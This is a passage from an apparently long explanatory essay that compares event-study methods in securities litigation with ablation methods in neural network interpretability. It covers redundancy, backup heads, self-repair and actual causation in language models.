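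The choice of model matters much less when the window is short and the events fall on different dates. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu used five methods to estimate how much companies' shares rose on the day their addition to the S&P 500 index was announced in the 1980s, and all five gave estimates between 3.05% and 3.27%. These shares had been rising unusually fast for months beforehand, which some researchers attribute to investors buying early. A synthetic control removed almost all of this earlier rise, so the rise may instead reflect the kind of company that gets into the index.

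Long windows are much riskier because small daily errors add up. If the estimate of β is off by 0.1 and the market earns 6% a year more than safe assets, the error after three years is 1.8%. One study found that companies lost about 4% over the three years after buying another company, so that error would be nearly half of the reported effect.

Synthetic controls don't reliably solve this problem either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu tested several methods on close takeover contests, where the losing bidder shows roughly what would have happened to the winner without the purchase. Over three years, most of the methods, including the standard synthetic control, estimated much larger losses than the comparison with losing bidders did. Only a variant that estimates the hidden influences from the other stocks came reasonably close. They conclude that a natural comparison group is far better than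 any of the models over long periods.

### Dividing a price drop in court

Courts often have to apply event studies to one firm on one date, where the method is weakest. Investors who sue a company for fraud usually point to a fall in its share price when the truth came out. In *Halliburton II* (2014), the US Supreme Court let companies block a class action by showing that the alleged lie had not affected the price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is the Event Study Methodology Reliable In Securities Litigation?* (2015) predicted that the ruling would make event studies even more important in such cases.

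Experts in securities cases typically apply the 95% standard from academic research. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Toward a Better Understanding of Event Studies in Securities Litigation* (2016) points out that this standard usually produces a very high rate of false negatives when a study covers a single firm. In MacKinlay's calculation, a test on one firm would miss a true 2% effect 83% of the time. A court that treats a statistically insignificant result as proof of no effect will therefore often be wrong.

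The falls that pass the test tend to overstate the true effect. Brav and Heaton (2015), in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, explain that low power and confounding news together push the estimates upwards. Suppose revealing a fraud lowers a share price by 2% and σ is again 2%. Only an abnormal fall of more than 3.9% is statistically significant, so the fall passes the test only when chance or other bad news adds to it. The average significant fall is about 5%, so damages based on it would be about two and a half times the correct amount.

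Dove, Heath and Heaton (2019) developed corrections for this bias in *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation*. They also argued that low power leaves companies with too little incentive to avoid fraud. The two errors don't cancel in any individual case, since some companies pay too much and others pay nothing.

Courts also want to know how much of a price drop the fraud caused. Suppose a company admits to false accounts and cuts its sales forecast in the same press release, and the abnormal return is −10%. The event study measures only the total. The admission might have caused 7 points of the fall and the forecast 3, or the reverse. One piece of news might even have raised the price while the other lowered it by more than 10%. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* makes the same point about disclosures that arrive together. Brav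 and Heaton think some courts expect experts to divide such a drop more precisely than is realistic. They recommend that experts report the power of their tests and that courts allow some flexibility with confounding news.

If the company released the two pieces of news a few hours apart, researchers may be able to separate their effects using prices from during the day. They can also compare many events in which the mix of news differs. MacKinlay describes a study by Asquith and Mullins of companies that announced sales of new shares. They related each company's abnormal return to the size of the sale and the shares' earlier performance, and found that larger sales went with larger falls.

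An expert could similarly estimate how much a forecast cut of this size usually lowers a company's share price. If the estimate is 4%, subtracting it leaves 6% for the admission of fraud. But 4% is an average over other companies, and this company's forecast cut could easily have lowered its price by 1% or 8%. The subtraction also ignores any interaction between the two, such as investors reacting more strongly to a poor forecast from a company whose accounts they no longer trust, which might have happened here.

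A lie can also affect a share price by keeping it from falling. If investors already expect good results and the company falsely confirms them, the price may not change, although the truth would have lowered it. An event study of the day of the lie would show an abnormal return near zero.

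## How can testing one part at a time give the wrong answer?

Removing one part of a neural network may leave the output unchanged even though that part was producing it, because another part was already doing the same job or took over. When parts interact in other ways, a part may look more important than it is, or its effect may be hidden within that of a larger group.

### Five patterns in small numbers

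Suppose the score for some behaviour is 1 in the intact network. The table shows how far the score falls when a researcher removes part *A*₁, part *A*₂ or both, under five simple rules. In the first row, each part contributes 0.01. In the other rows, a part has the value 1 when present and 0 when removed.

| Pattern | Rule for the score | Fall without *A*₁ | Fall without *A*₂ | Fall without both |
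|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small causes | *A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*₁₀₀ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Overdetermination | min(1, *A*₁ + *A*₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup | *A*₁, or *A*₂ if *A*₁ is gone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Joint requirement | *A*₁ × *A*₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancellation | 1 + *A*₁ − *A*₂ | 1 | −1 (a rise) | 0 |

When a score has many small causes, testing one part at a time measures each part's effect correctly. A part with a slightly larger effect than the others is a real cause, but it explains only about 1% of the score. Mistaking it for the whole explanation is easy to catch, because the separate effects add up to the total and measuring the total shows how much is missing.

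*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a likely example. It removed the five most important components one at a time, in a general-purpose model and a medical one. On one test of jargon, removing head 24 of layer 17 lowered accuracy by 6.49% in the general model and 7.29% in the medical one, while removing any of the other four components changed it by less than 0.7%. On a second test no component stood out, and the paper concludes that many components contribute. But the small individual effects could equally come from redundancy, so the paper's cumulative removal of components is also important.

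In the overdetermination row, both parts are active and either is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing just one part changes nothing, so each part seems to do nothing when tested alone, but removing both destroys the behaviour.

The backup row has the same numbers, although *A*₂ does nothing until *A*₁ is gone. A researcher therefore can't distinguish the two patterns from the score alone and would have to look at *A*₂ itself, which becomes active after *A*₁ is removed if it is a backup and doesn't change if it isn't. Backups can also be incomplete. If *A*₂ replaces only 0.7 of the score, removing *A*₁ lowers the score by 0.3, and *A*₁ appears to be a minor contributor even though it was producing the whole score.

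If a behaviour needs two parts together, testing them one at a time overstates their combined effect. Removing either part stops the behaviour, so each seems responsible for all of it, and the separate effects sum to 2 when the total is only 1. The flash crash would be an example if it needed both the large sell order and a fragile market.

In the cancellation row, testing each part separately does find both. The test fails when the "one part" removed is a whole layer containing both, because their effects cancel and removing the layer changes nothing. Cancellation can also exaggerate a part's share of the behaviour. If one head adds 1.5 to the score and another subtracts 0.5, the net effect is 1, so the first head accounts for 150% of it.

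### Counterfactuals and the rock throwers

Ablation relies on the idea, stated by David Hume in 1748, that a cause is something without which its effect would never have come about. David Lewis turned this into a formal theory in 1973, in which an event *E* depends on an event *C* if *E* would have occurred had *C* occurred, and would not have occurred had *C* not occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains that Lewis judged such claims by comparing possible worlds by how similar they are, whereas interpretability researchers can test the claims directly.

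But the theory has other problems, and Mueller argues that interpretability researchers adopted it without paying much attention to them. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock or on Billy's. The theory then implies that neither rock broke the bottle, which seems wrong.

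Mueller thinks such coincidences are rare in everyday life but likely in a network, where all the neurons in a layer act at once and some will have similar effects. He imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a third that predicts the names of countries. If every test prompt contains both kinds of term, removing either neuron alone may have little effect on the third. A more varied set of prompts would include some with only one kind of term, and on those, removing the neuron that detects it would have a clear effect.

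### Why dependence need not carry along a chain

Now suppose that Billy sees Suzy throw and doesn't throw his own rock. The shattering still doesn't depend on her throw, because Billy would have thrown if she hadn't. But once he has held back, the shattering depends on Suzy's rock being in flight, and the flight depends on her throw. Lewis counted *C* as a cause of *E* whenever a chain of dependences links them, so by his definition Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering. Halpern and Pearl note in *Causes and Explanations* that Lewis insisted on chains partly to deal with such cases.

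Chains of dependence can also count something as a cause when it isn't one. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, reported by Hitchcock (2001). A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the boulder didn't save the hiker, who would have been safe without it.

The same thing happens in a network if part *A* raises part *B* by 1, *B* raises the score by 1, and *A* also lowers the score directly by 1. Removing *B* lowers the score by 1, but removing *A* leaves it unchanged because the loss through *B* cancels the gain from removing *A*'s direct effect. A diagram with an arrow from *A* to *B* and another from *B* to the output would give a false impression of *A*'s overall effect.

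The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has shown that dependence does carry along a chain from *A* through *B* to *C* if *A* can produce every value that *B* can take and every path from *A* to *C* runs through *B*. The boulder fails the second condition because it also threatens the hiker directly. Mueller expects most parts of a network to fail too, because many other neurons help to set *B* and information can usually reach the output by some other route. The entire residual stream at a given layer would qualify as a bottleneck, but it is too large to explain much.

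If a circuit includes only parts that affect the model's final output, it may omit the parts that build its important features. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a layer-3 feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing led into it. When he searched again for parts that affected that feature's activation instead of the model's output, he found first-layer features for particular numbers. These fed features for runs of numbers and then for increasing runs.

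The new search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may just reflect the texts Mueller used. Including every local dependence would make a circuit unreadable, so he recommends including only some of them and testing on varied data to exclude features that are relevant to only a few prompts.

### Cut-offs and two objections

Mueller argues that the causes missed by testing one part at a time may not be a random sample. If networks represent some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single tests will systematically hide the more redundant kinds. This is his reply to the objection that missing a few causes is acceptable because nobody can test every combination of parts. It is a good reason not to assume that the omissions are harmless, but it depends on a difference in redundancy that Mueller suggests and doesn't demonstrate.

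The other objection is that the bottle in the rock-throwing example either breaks or doesn't, whereas effects in networks come in degrees. Lewis later revised his theory to include influence on how and when an event occurs. If effects are graded, testing one part at a time should at least reveal a partial cause as partial.

Mueller answers that graded effects can shrink in the same situations. Suppose the score follows a logistic curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which flattens out near 1. Let two parts each add 4 to *x* and everything else contribute −2. The score is 0.998 with both parts, 0.881 with one and 0.119 with neither. Removing one part lowers the score by 0.117, which is 13% of the drop from removing both. A researcher who keeps parts with at least 15% of the total effect would discard both, although together they produce the whole effect.

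A cut-off therefore makes causes all-or-nothing again, as in the rock-throwing example, even when effects add up. If a hundred parts contribute between 0.9% and 1.1% each, then with a 1% cut-off some count as causes and others that contribute almost as much do not, and with a 2% cut-off none do.

Mueller also admits that causes in a network will often add up, in which case each has a measurable effect and single tests can find it. By 2024, when he wrote, researchers had observed backups in language models. They had also shown that simultaneous overdetermination was possible, but nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller establishes that single tests can miss causes, but not how often this happens.

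### AND, OR and ADDER gates

One remedy that Mueller proposes is to test parts in both directions: remove a part when it is active, and also activate it when it isn't. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out which arrangements each direction can find. They sort the connections into a part by how the part combines them. At an AND gate all the inputs are necessary, at an OR gate any one of them is enough, and at an ADDER gate each makes its own contribution. With two inputs and a total effect of 1, the results are:

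| Gate | Loss from removing one input | Gain from restoring only one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER, equal inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The loss minus the gain is the interaction term introduced with the two patching formulas. It is 1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. Testing only by removal therefore misses OR gates, and testing only by restoration misses AND gates.

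Most automatic methods for finding circuits use removal alone. Chen and colleagues tried three such methods on a tiny transformer they built with two attention heads joined by an OR gate. A greedy search removes the first head and permanently discards it because the output doesn't change. Removing the second head then does change the output, so the search reports a circuit with only that head. If it had started with the second head, it would have reported only the first. A method that learns which connections to keep also found only one head, and which one depended on the starting values. A method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each head found neither, because it makes each estimate with the other head still active.

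A circuit with only one of the two heads reproduces 100% of the behaviour, so a faithfulness test cannot show that anything is missing. A researcher could then in good faith report that head as the single cause, with a perfect score as support, even though the search order determined which head they found.

Chen and colleagues then studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They searched for circuits by both removal and restoration. They classified connections found only by removal as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. The AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs, while the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same job. This is what one would expect if the heads joined by an OR gate are alternatives to each other.

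ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which fits Mueller's view that effects are often additive. The count of each gate type is less informative because it depends on the search method. The greedy search found roughly equal numbers of all three types, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections.

It is less clear whether these OR gates are the simultaneous overdetermination that was missing in 2024. Chen and colleagues report that removing a single OR connection changed the output very little, but this follows partly from how they sorted the connections, since a connection counts as OR only if the removal search missed it. They also describe the alternatives as either backups or interchangeable, which leaves open whether both were active at once.

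The boundaries between the types also depend on the cut-off. In the logistic example, removing one part lowers the total by 13%, and restoring one recovers 87% of it. The pair counts as an OR gate with a cut-off of 15% and as an ADDER gate with a cut-off of 10%. Chen and colleagues deal with this by making the two circuits equal in size, because otherwise many ADDER connections end up in the wrong class. This convention is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the boundary is in the right place.

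Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of the combined search is largely theoretical, because its circuits were about as faithful as removal-only circuits of the same size. But the combined circuits included more of what the model relied on, since removing them did more damage.

### Holding other events fixed

Work on *actual causation*, the study of what caused a particular event, offers a way to separate backups from overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) shows why this matters with an example in which a lender rejects Alice's loan application because she is a woman, and so never runs a credit check that she would have failed. If she had been a man, the lender would have run the check and rejected the application anyway. Comparing only the two outcomes would suggest that her gender made no difference.

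Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an influential definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it to three conditions:

1. The proposed cause and the effect both happened.
2. Changing the proposed cause would have prevented the effect, if some set of other variables (possibly none) had kept the values they actually took.
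3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the second condition.

In the version where Suzy and Billy both throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's rock never hits the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw changes nothing, whatever else we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock still hits, so his throw is not a cause. In Alice's case, the fact to hold fixed is that she did not fail a credit check.

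A researcher can do the same in a network by freezing *A*₂ at the value it had in the intact run and then removing *A*₁. If *A*₂ is a backup, its frozen value is 0, so removing *A*₁ lowers the score from 1 to 0. This shows the effect of *A*₁, which did not appear in the ordinary ablation.

Freezing doesn't help with overdetermination, because *A*₂ was already active and freezing it keeps the score at 1. In Halpern's example, a forest burns after a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough. Under his definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only *part of a cause*. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause in its own right. The definition distinguishes overdetermination, backups and joint requirements, but finding an overdetermined cause still requires changing several things at once.

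The number of such sets can grow quickly. Halpern discusses an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. Eight of the winner's voters would have to switch sides to reverse the result, since seven switches would still leave it at 10 to 9. No single vote is a cause of the victory, but any group of eight votes for the winner is, and there are 24,310 such groups. A behaviour with many small causes and a threshold would have the same structure.

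Halpern's definition also has some awkward consequences. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the antidote saves the person's life and so counts as a cause of survival, even though the assassin wouldn't have added poison without it. Halpern accepts that his definition alone gives the wrong answer here, so he also considers which alternatives are normal.

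The same thing happens in a network when part *A* raises the score through *B* and lowers it directly. Removing *A* has no overall effect, but holding its direct influence fixed shows an effect of 1. Both numbers are correct. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains that fixing everything off a path is a way to measure causation along that path. A researcher who freezes other parts should therefore describe the result as an effect along one path.

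The choice of variables can also change the answer. Suppose the forest-fire model includes separate variables for a fire started by the lightning alone, by the match alone and by both together. If the first two, which did not happen, are held fixed, taking away either the lightning or the match prevents the fire, so each counts as a cause on its own. Halpern defends this result on the grounds that including these variables means caring about how the fire started. He also says he knows no convincing way to prove any definition right. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate a principle that a theory of causation should respect. Because the choice of variables matters, an analysis of a network's attention heads and an analysis of its features may give different lists of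 causes for the same output.

Researchers have begun to apply Halpern's definition to neural network predictions, as in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026). Finding every cause still takes a great deal of computation. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method that provably lists all of them, and its experiments show that the method is practical for up to 15 variables. Pythia-1b has 128 attention heads in addition to its neurons, and the heads alone form 8,128 pairs and 341,376 groups of three.

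### Can controls solve the problem?

In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) studied how a model works out whom a pronoun refers to, and found that 23 of 64 attention heads had a significant effect. They warn that testing one head at a time counts each head as a separate contributor even when several are needed together, and can miss heads when any one of them would be enough. Testing every combination would be intractable, so they suggest using optimisation to search for promising sets.

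Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that every science that learns by intervening has to deal with overdetermination, including neuroscience, not just interpretability. Scientists respond by developing suitable controls. He compares a network to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. An investigator with a time machine could go back and prevent each in turn, and researchers can effectively do this with a network by running it again on the same input. If a behaviour turns out to have two sufficient causes, that discovery is part of the explanation.

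This is a good reply to the claim that overdetermination makes causal explanation impossible, but it gives less reason to trust the usual experiments. If the house burns down both times, the grease fire and the lightning may each have been sufficient, or faulty wiring may have been the only cause. To rule out the wiring, the investigator needs to make another trip and prevent both the grease fire and the lightning.

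In the control that Yetman describes in most detail, the researcher intervenes to change one piece of information, then checks whether a classifier can still read another piece from the activations. This guards against crediting the wrong information, but it doesn't locate a second sufficient cause. The investigator of a house fire at least has two suspected causes, whereas researchers often don't know which other part of a network to remove, and testing parts one at a time, which would normally identify it, shows no effect.

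## How common are backups and redundancy in language models?

Researchers have found backups or redundant parts in several families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 7 billion parameters. When they remove an important part, later parts often make up for some of the loss and occasionally for all of it. Researchers know much less about how often this happens across everything a model can do, because the most detailed studies cover only a few simple tasks.

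### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model predicts who received something. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the text stops before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of these sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

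They traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Three of the groups (duplicate token heads, induction heads and previous token heads) detect that "John" has already appeared. The other four act at the end of the sentence:

- Four *S-inhibition heads* use that signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
- Three *name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
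- Two *negative name mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Eight *backup name mover heads* take over the copying when the name movers are missing.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups while checking whether they had overlooked any name movers. They removed all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The score fell by only 5%. They then searched for heads that now affected the output directly and called the eight strongest backups.

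In the intact model, four of these eight heads behave much like name movers, but another copies "John", the wrong answer. The number eight depends on where the researchers stopped counting.

Testing whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour would not have revealed the backups. A smaller circuit without the backups and negative heads scored within 0.1 of the full model, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Even the larger circuit is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues searched for heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently, they found a set whose removal left the two scores 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original score.

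The MLPs showed a similar pattern. The model still did the task well after the removal of any one MLP except the first, but it failed after the removal of all the MLPs that follow the first. Either redundancy or many small contributions could explain this.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a larger model by removing whole layers. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts.

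"The Hydra Effect" compares two measures of an attention layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred word. The *total effect* is how far that logit falls when the layer is removed and everything after it recomputes. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect because changes in later layers offset some of the loss. Without these changes, one would expect the total effect to be larger, since removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on it. The compensation was strongest when the removed layer was in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

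Sometimes the restoration came from a later attention layer that contributed more, as a backup would. It also came from the late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred word but lowered it less when that word had less support. After layer 23 of 32 was removed, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

In the second route, nothing takes over the removed layer's job. Suppose a layer adds 1 to a logit, and a later MLP subtracts 70% of whatever the layer adds. Removing the layer lowers the logit by 0.3, which looks like 70% repair compared with the layer's direct effect of 1. But the layer's net contribution was only ever 0.3, which the ablation measured correctly, so the 70% figure overstates how much of the layer's work other parts took over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classes the Hydra effect as overdetermination, but neither route requires two sufficient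 causes to be active at once.

### Self-repair in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while models processed ordinary text, which is a broader test than factual prompts and a less drastic change than removing a whole layer. They tested Pythia-1b on a million tokens of its training data and ran similar tests on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the difference of 0.3 as *self-repair*.

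Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, though it was usually partial. Even for a single head, the amount varied widely from one word to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. They conclude that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads, fits the data.

Some of the self-repair is an artefact of *normalisation*. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with no later heads or MLPs to respond, the change is:

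Change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect

*S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's effect seems to have been repaired, although no other part has changed what it does. The artefact grows with the logit, so it matters less for a difference between two logits. A difference of 3.56 would gain only 0.07 from the same rescaling.

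Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They warn that this figure is only a rough indication. Dividing by small direct effects produced extreme values, so they capped each word's percentage between 0 and 100. The result also depends on the type of ablation. In one head of Pythia-160M, the normalisation's divisor shrank on 91% of the words tested when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. They recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

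Another part of the self-repair comes from individual MLP neurons that lower the correct word's score, but lower it less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 often offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the words, so a list of backup neurons from one prompt may be of little use for another.

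Partial repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and Rushing and Nanda point out that such a head can lose much of its measured effect and still stand out. Researchers are most likely to miss heads near the cut-off and heads that other parts replace completely.

### Finding backups by removing the main part first

If a head does nothing until another one fails, no test of that head alone in the intact model can distinguish it from an irrelevant head. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, get around this by measuring each head's effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed:

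Score of head *u* = size of *u*'s effect without the main heads − size of *u*'s effect with them

A backup should score high because its effect grows. A head that has the same effect in both conditions scores zero. Each candidate needs two measurements, so the total grows with the number of heads, not the number of possible groups.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2's name movers. It ranked a randomly chosen backup from the 2022 list above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. The backups kept about 80% of their growth when normalisation was held fixed, so most of their response is not an artefact of normalisation.

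These experiments also show how much an ordinary ablation understates the name movers' role. In Gong and colleagues' tests, removing the name movers lowered the score from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 0.28. Meanwhile, the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze the backups at their original outputs, the score fell by a further 0.57. The name movers' effect was then 0.85, about three times what the ordinary ablation showed. (*Slaying the Hydra* also ranks the name movers above their backups once later heads are held fixed, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues report.)

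The backups were already contributing before the name movers disappeared, so they were not pure backups. The 2022 list also seems incomplete, because freezing the eight heads that the new method ranked highest caused a drop of 0.90, more than freezing the eight on the list.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a direct measure of how much each head repaired, in twelve cases covering four kinds of head. The two rankings agreed more often than chance in eleven cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding the heads their method chose improved a circuit more than adding random heads did, but in three of the eight, adding the model's next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well as adding the chosen ones.

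The method also requires knowing in advance which heads are the main ones, so it helps little with overdetermination, where removing single heads doesn't show which heads to start with.

### Does redundancy grow during training?

A head that is necessary early in training may stop being necessary later. Dong (2026) tested this in *The Kinetics of Training* on the Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Dong studied the models' ability to copy a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. This ability relies on a head that records which token came before each token and an induction head that uses this record to find what followed the current token last time.

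Soon after the ability appeared in the smallest model, only these two heads were individually necessary. By the end of training, no single head was necessary in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed at 0.95 whichever head Dong removed. Removing one or two heads was enough to destroy the ability in the small or early models, while the large or late ones required removing three together.

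This is some of the most direct evidence that redundancy can grow, but it concerns one simple ability. The comparison is between small or early models and large or late ones, so it cannot separate the effects of size and longer training. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because removing a head could make the correct answer much less likely without changing which answer is most likely. The redundancy is still modest, since removing three particular heads of Pythia-1b's 128 was enough to destroy the ability.

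In a separate set of tests, mostly closer to when abilities first appear, Dong found 32 cases with at least two individually necessary heads, across seven abilities including subject-verb agreement and counting. Removing one of the necessary heads left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random head left all of it. The loss is large partly because Dong selected cases in which single heads had already proved necessary. Still, the results show that strong dependence on single heads occurs in several tasks at that stage.

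### Readable units and the feature they share

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports what looks like redundancy among much smaller parts. Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter model in which a quarter of each MLP consisted of units that compute "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in the first layer responded to very common tokens, such as "the" and commas, separating them from content words. Removing it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (0.001 nats is a change of about 0.1% in the probability of the correct word).

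Oskin then removed the whole direction that distinguishes common tokens from content words, which removed the feature from every unit in the layer that carried it. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. Oskin concludes that the model uses the feature but spreads it over many units, and that researchers should therefore remove directions instead of single units.

The model probably uses this feature, but the evidence for redundancy is weaker. Removing one unit among thousands could have a tiny effect simply because each unit contributes little. If the units were redundant, removing them together would do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, but Oskin does not report that comparison for this feature. Removing all the logical units from all twelve layers increased the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time add up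 to about 3.5. That suggests some redundancy between layers, though not necessarily among the units that carry this feature.

The ratio of 148 is also hard to interpret because Oskin does not give the absolute loss for either direction. A random direction may carry very little of the layer's activity, in which case almost any direction the model uses would do far more damage. A better control would be a direction that carries as much activity as the one tested. Fewer than ten units in the whole model had a clearly readable two-part meaning, and because the MLP design is unusual, ordinary models may not behave the same way.

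### What produces redundancy?

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. It could still add to redundancy, but testing this would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break parts even without dropout, which would have a similar effect.

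Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, that the residual stream holds a draft prediction which each layer refines. Several heads might be able to copy a name, but the later ones do so only if the name still needs copying. In support of this, they found that GPT-2's backups began copying names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. The backups also sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing removed. The idea may not apply to every head, since Rushing and Nanda's informal impression was that later parts do not repair the loss of induction heads. That impression is compatible with Dong's result if the extra copying heads are all active at once, because then none of them has to change when another is removed.

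Narrow tests can also make parts of a model look more redundant than they are. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce exact duplicates, but two heads that do different things across all text may do the same thing on one type of sentence. The varied behaviour of GPT-2's backups fits this explanation. Testing the same heads on a wider range of text would show how much their functions overlap.

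Larger models may have room for extra copies, and longer training may give those copies time to form. Dong's results fit both explanations. Testing every size of Pythia at the same points in training would help distinguish between the two, and the saved models needed are public.

### Frontier-size models

The largest model in these studies of self-repair has about 7 billion parameters, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues' circuit experiments go up to 8 billion. Frontier models are far larger and are trained extensively after they learn to predict text. If redundancy keeps growing with size or training, removing one part at a time will miss more in frontier models. Dong's increase from one or two heads to three, for a single ability, is far too little evidence to predict how much more.

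None of these studies measured how often a frontier model's important heads have backups, how much of the apparent repair remains when normalisation is held fixed, or how many parts a researcher must remove together before an ability fails. They also mostly score the prediction of a single word. A frontier model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, so it could make a mistake because of an ablation and later correct it, and a test that scored only the next word would miss the correction.

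## Is the circuit that researchers report the only one that fits?

If a network contains redundant parts, two researchers could report different circuits for the same behaviour, and both circuits could pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine its value. Knowing the sum of two numbers doesn't identify either of them. For the same reason, an event study can't divide a 10% price drop between an admission of fraud and a poor forecast. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable under the standards that interpretability researchers normally use.

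### Listing every explanation of a small network

They used networks small enough to check very large numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its inputs *A* and *B* is true. An explanation has to give both the algorithm and where in the network each step happens. For XOR, the algorithm could be "*A* or *B*, but not both" or "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*".

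Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways:

- *Locate, then interpret*: find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs by itself, then work out what each neuron in it computes.
- *Interpret, then locate*: propose an algorithm, then search for neurons that match its steps. The match is perfect if patching those neurons always changes the output in the way the algorithm predicts.

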